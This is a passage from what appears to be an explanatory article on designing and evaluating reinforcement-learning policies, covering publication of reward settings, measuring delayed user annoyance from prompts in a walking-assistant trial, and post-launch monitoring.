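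Others can repeat the checks only if the designer publishes the settings. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined ten papers closely and found that only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and step length.

### Measuring after the prompts stop

If a trial sends prompts evenly over 90 days and T is 60, about half of the annoyance they cause comes after the trial ends. The annoyance takes another 137 days to fall to a tenth of its day-90 level. A team that can't wait that long could stop prompting a random subset of users halfway through the trial. By day 90, those users' annoyance would have fallen by about half, and the team could compare them with users who were still receiving prompts.

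*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Estimating Long-term Treatment Effects* (2022) addresses the related problem of estimating the long-run difference between two policies from a short experiment, using a gamma that the decision maker chooses. The estimate can include slow harm only if the experiment measures something that reflects that harm.

Zhao recommends monitoring actions, outcomes and subgroups after launch, and reviewing or withdrawing a policy if any of these drift. For the walking assistant, the monitoring should include asking people who have deleted the app how they feel about health prompts, since the most annoyed users are probably among them.
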